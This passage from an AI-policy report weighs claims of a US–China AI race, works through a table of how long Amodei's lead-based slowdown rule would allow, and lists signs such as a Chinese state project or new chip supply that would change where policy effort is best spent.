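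Others reply that the competition is real, whatever people call it. Dario Amodei warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI eventually, so the lack of a state project today wouldn't reassure him. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and their models are only months behind.

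Both men also have money at stake. Amodei runs an AI company, and Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. That is a reason to check their claims, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The disagreement is partly about what "race" means. Chinese and American companies clearly compete for customers and prestige, and both governments want strong AI industries. There is much less evidence that China's government is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. Transformer notes that China's AI+ Initiative, a national plan for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. An official can take the commercial competition seriously without assuming there is a secret race to superintelligence, and should probably say which of the two a policy is meant to address.

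Talk of an AI race has probably made a dangerous race somewhat more likely, mainly by giving American companies a good argument against regulation. But companies would still compete for customers and investors without such talk, and nobody has shown how much slower they would go.

### How large a lead is enough

Some policies depend directly on how close the rival is. Under Amodei's rule, for example, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If China agreed to slow down too, the limit would no longer apply in the same way.

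His rule depends on the size of the lead and how much of it the United States would insist on keeping. Suppose the United States insists on keeping at least three months of its lead and develops AI at half its current speed. If China carries on as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month. But Chinese companies rely partly on copying American models, so they might slow down too. If they slowed by half as much as the Americans, the lead would shrink half as fast.

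| Estimated lead | Months the US could give up | Half speed lasts, if China doesn't slow | Half speed lasts, if China slows by half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | no time | no time |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 4 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 6 | 12 months | 24 months |

Every lead in the table has appeared in an estimate or forecast of China's lag in 2026. The same rule would allow no slowdown or a two-year slowdown, depending on which figure officials believed. DeepSeek's claim to be two months behind would rule out any slowdown.

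The second number is even harder to establish. The people Qian asked in Washington couldn't name it, but they wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing down. She concluded from these policies that their real answer was "the larger, the better". If they insisted on keeping a nine-month lead, none of the leads in the table would allow any slowdown.

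Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies breathing room. That is reasonable if they use it. But one way to increase the lead is to make American AI improve faster, including by having AI systems do the research, which is what a slowdown is supposed to restrain. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. She thinks the underlying problem is anxiety about losing to China, which better measurements won't relieve.

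She may be right about the anxiety, but an agreed number would still help. Supporters of Amodei's rule could say now what lead they would accept, who should measure it and on which tests. If the lead reached that level and they asked for more, it would be clear that the lead had never been the real condition.

### Signs that should move attention

Someone who has chosen which actors to work on should decide in advance what would change that choice. Four developments would matter most.

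One new estimate of how far Chinese models lag American ones usually isn't enough to justify more work on China, because different methods can give very different lags for the same model. A change of three months or more on the same organisation's tests, across two successive Chinese models, would be much better evidence. Under the random-drift model earlier in this report, cutting the American lead from seven months to four raises the chance that China is ahead after two years from 20% to 32%. That would justify more work on China, though far less than headlines about China catching up would suggest.

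**A state-run project.** The clearest sign of a state-run project in China would be the government pooling chips from several companies. Transformer reported no concerted effort to do this, and says a serious state attempt to build AGI would require it. China would then become more important, but foreigners might lose much of their access to Chinese researchers. If China became twice as important and outsiders a quarter as effective, the next outsider would do half as much good there as before. In the United States, a government takeover of AI development would be a reason to switch from working on companies to working on the federal government, preferably before the takeover happened.

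A new source of chips counts only once a company has trained a leading model on them, since Japan's Fifth Generation project showed how little an announcement or a budget proves. If Chinese factories could supply such chips in volume, China's chance of being first would rise, and Dutch and Taiwanese export restrictions would matter less. In the three-actor example, C's importance fell to 1.18 when A and B could buy the same thing elsewhere. With 20 people already working on C, one more would be worth 0.059, about the same as one more on B.

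When a developer moves its headquarters abroad, very little may change if its engineers, investors and chips stay where they were. The move matters if a different government could now delay or stop a release. A leading company opening another sales office in India wouldn't matter much, but training its best models there might. If that company had a 10% chance of being first, and work through India could shift its project by 10 points, India's importance in the earlier example would rise from 0.2 to 1.18. India would then be a better choice than A with up to about 84 people already working on India, instead of 14.
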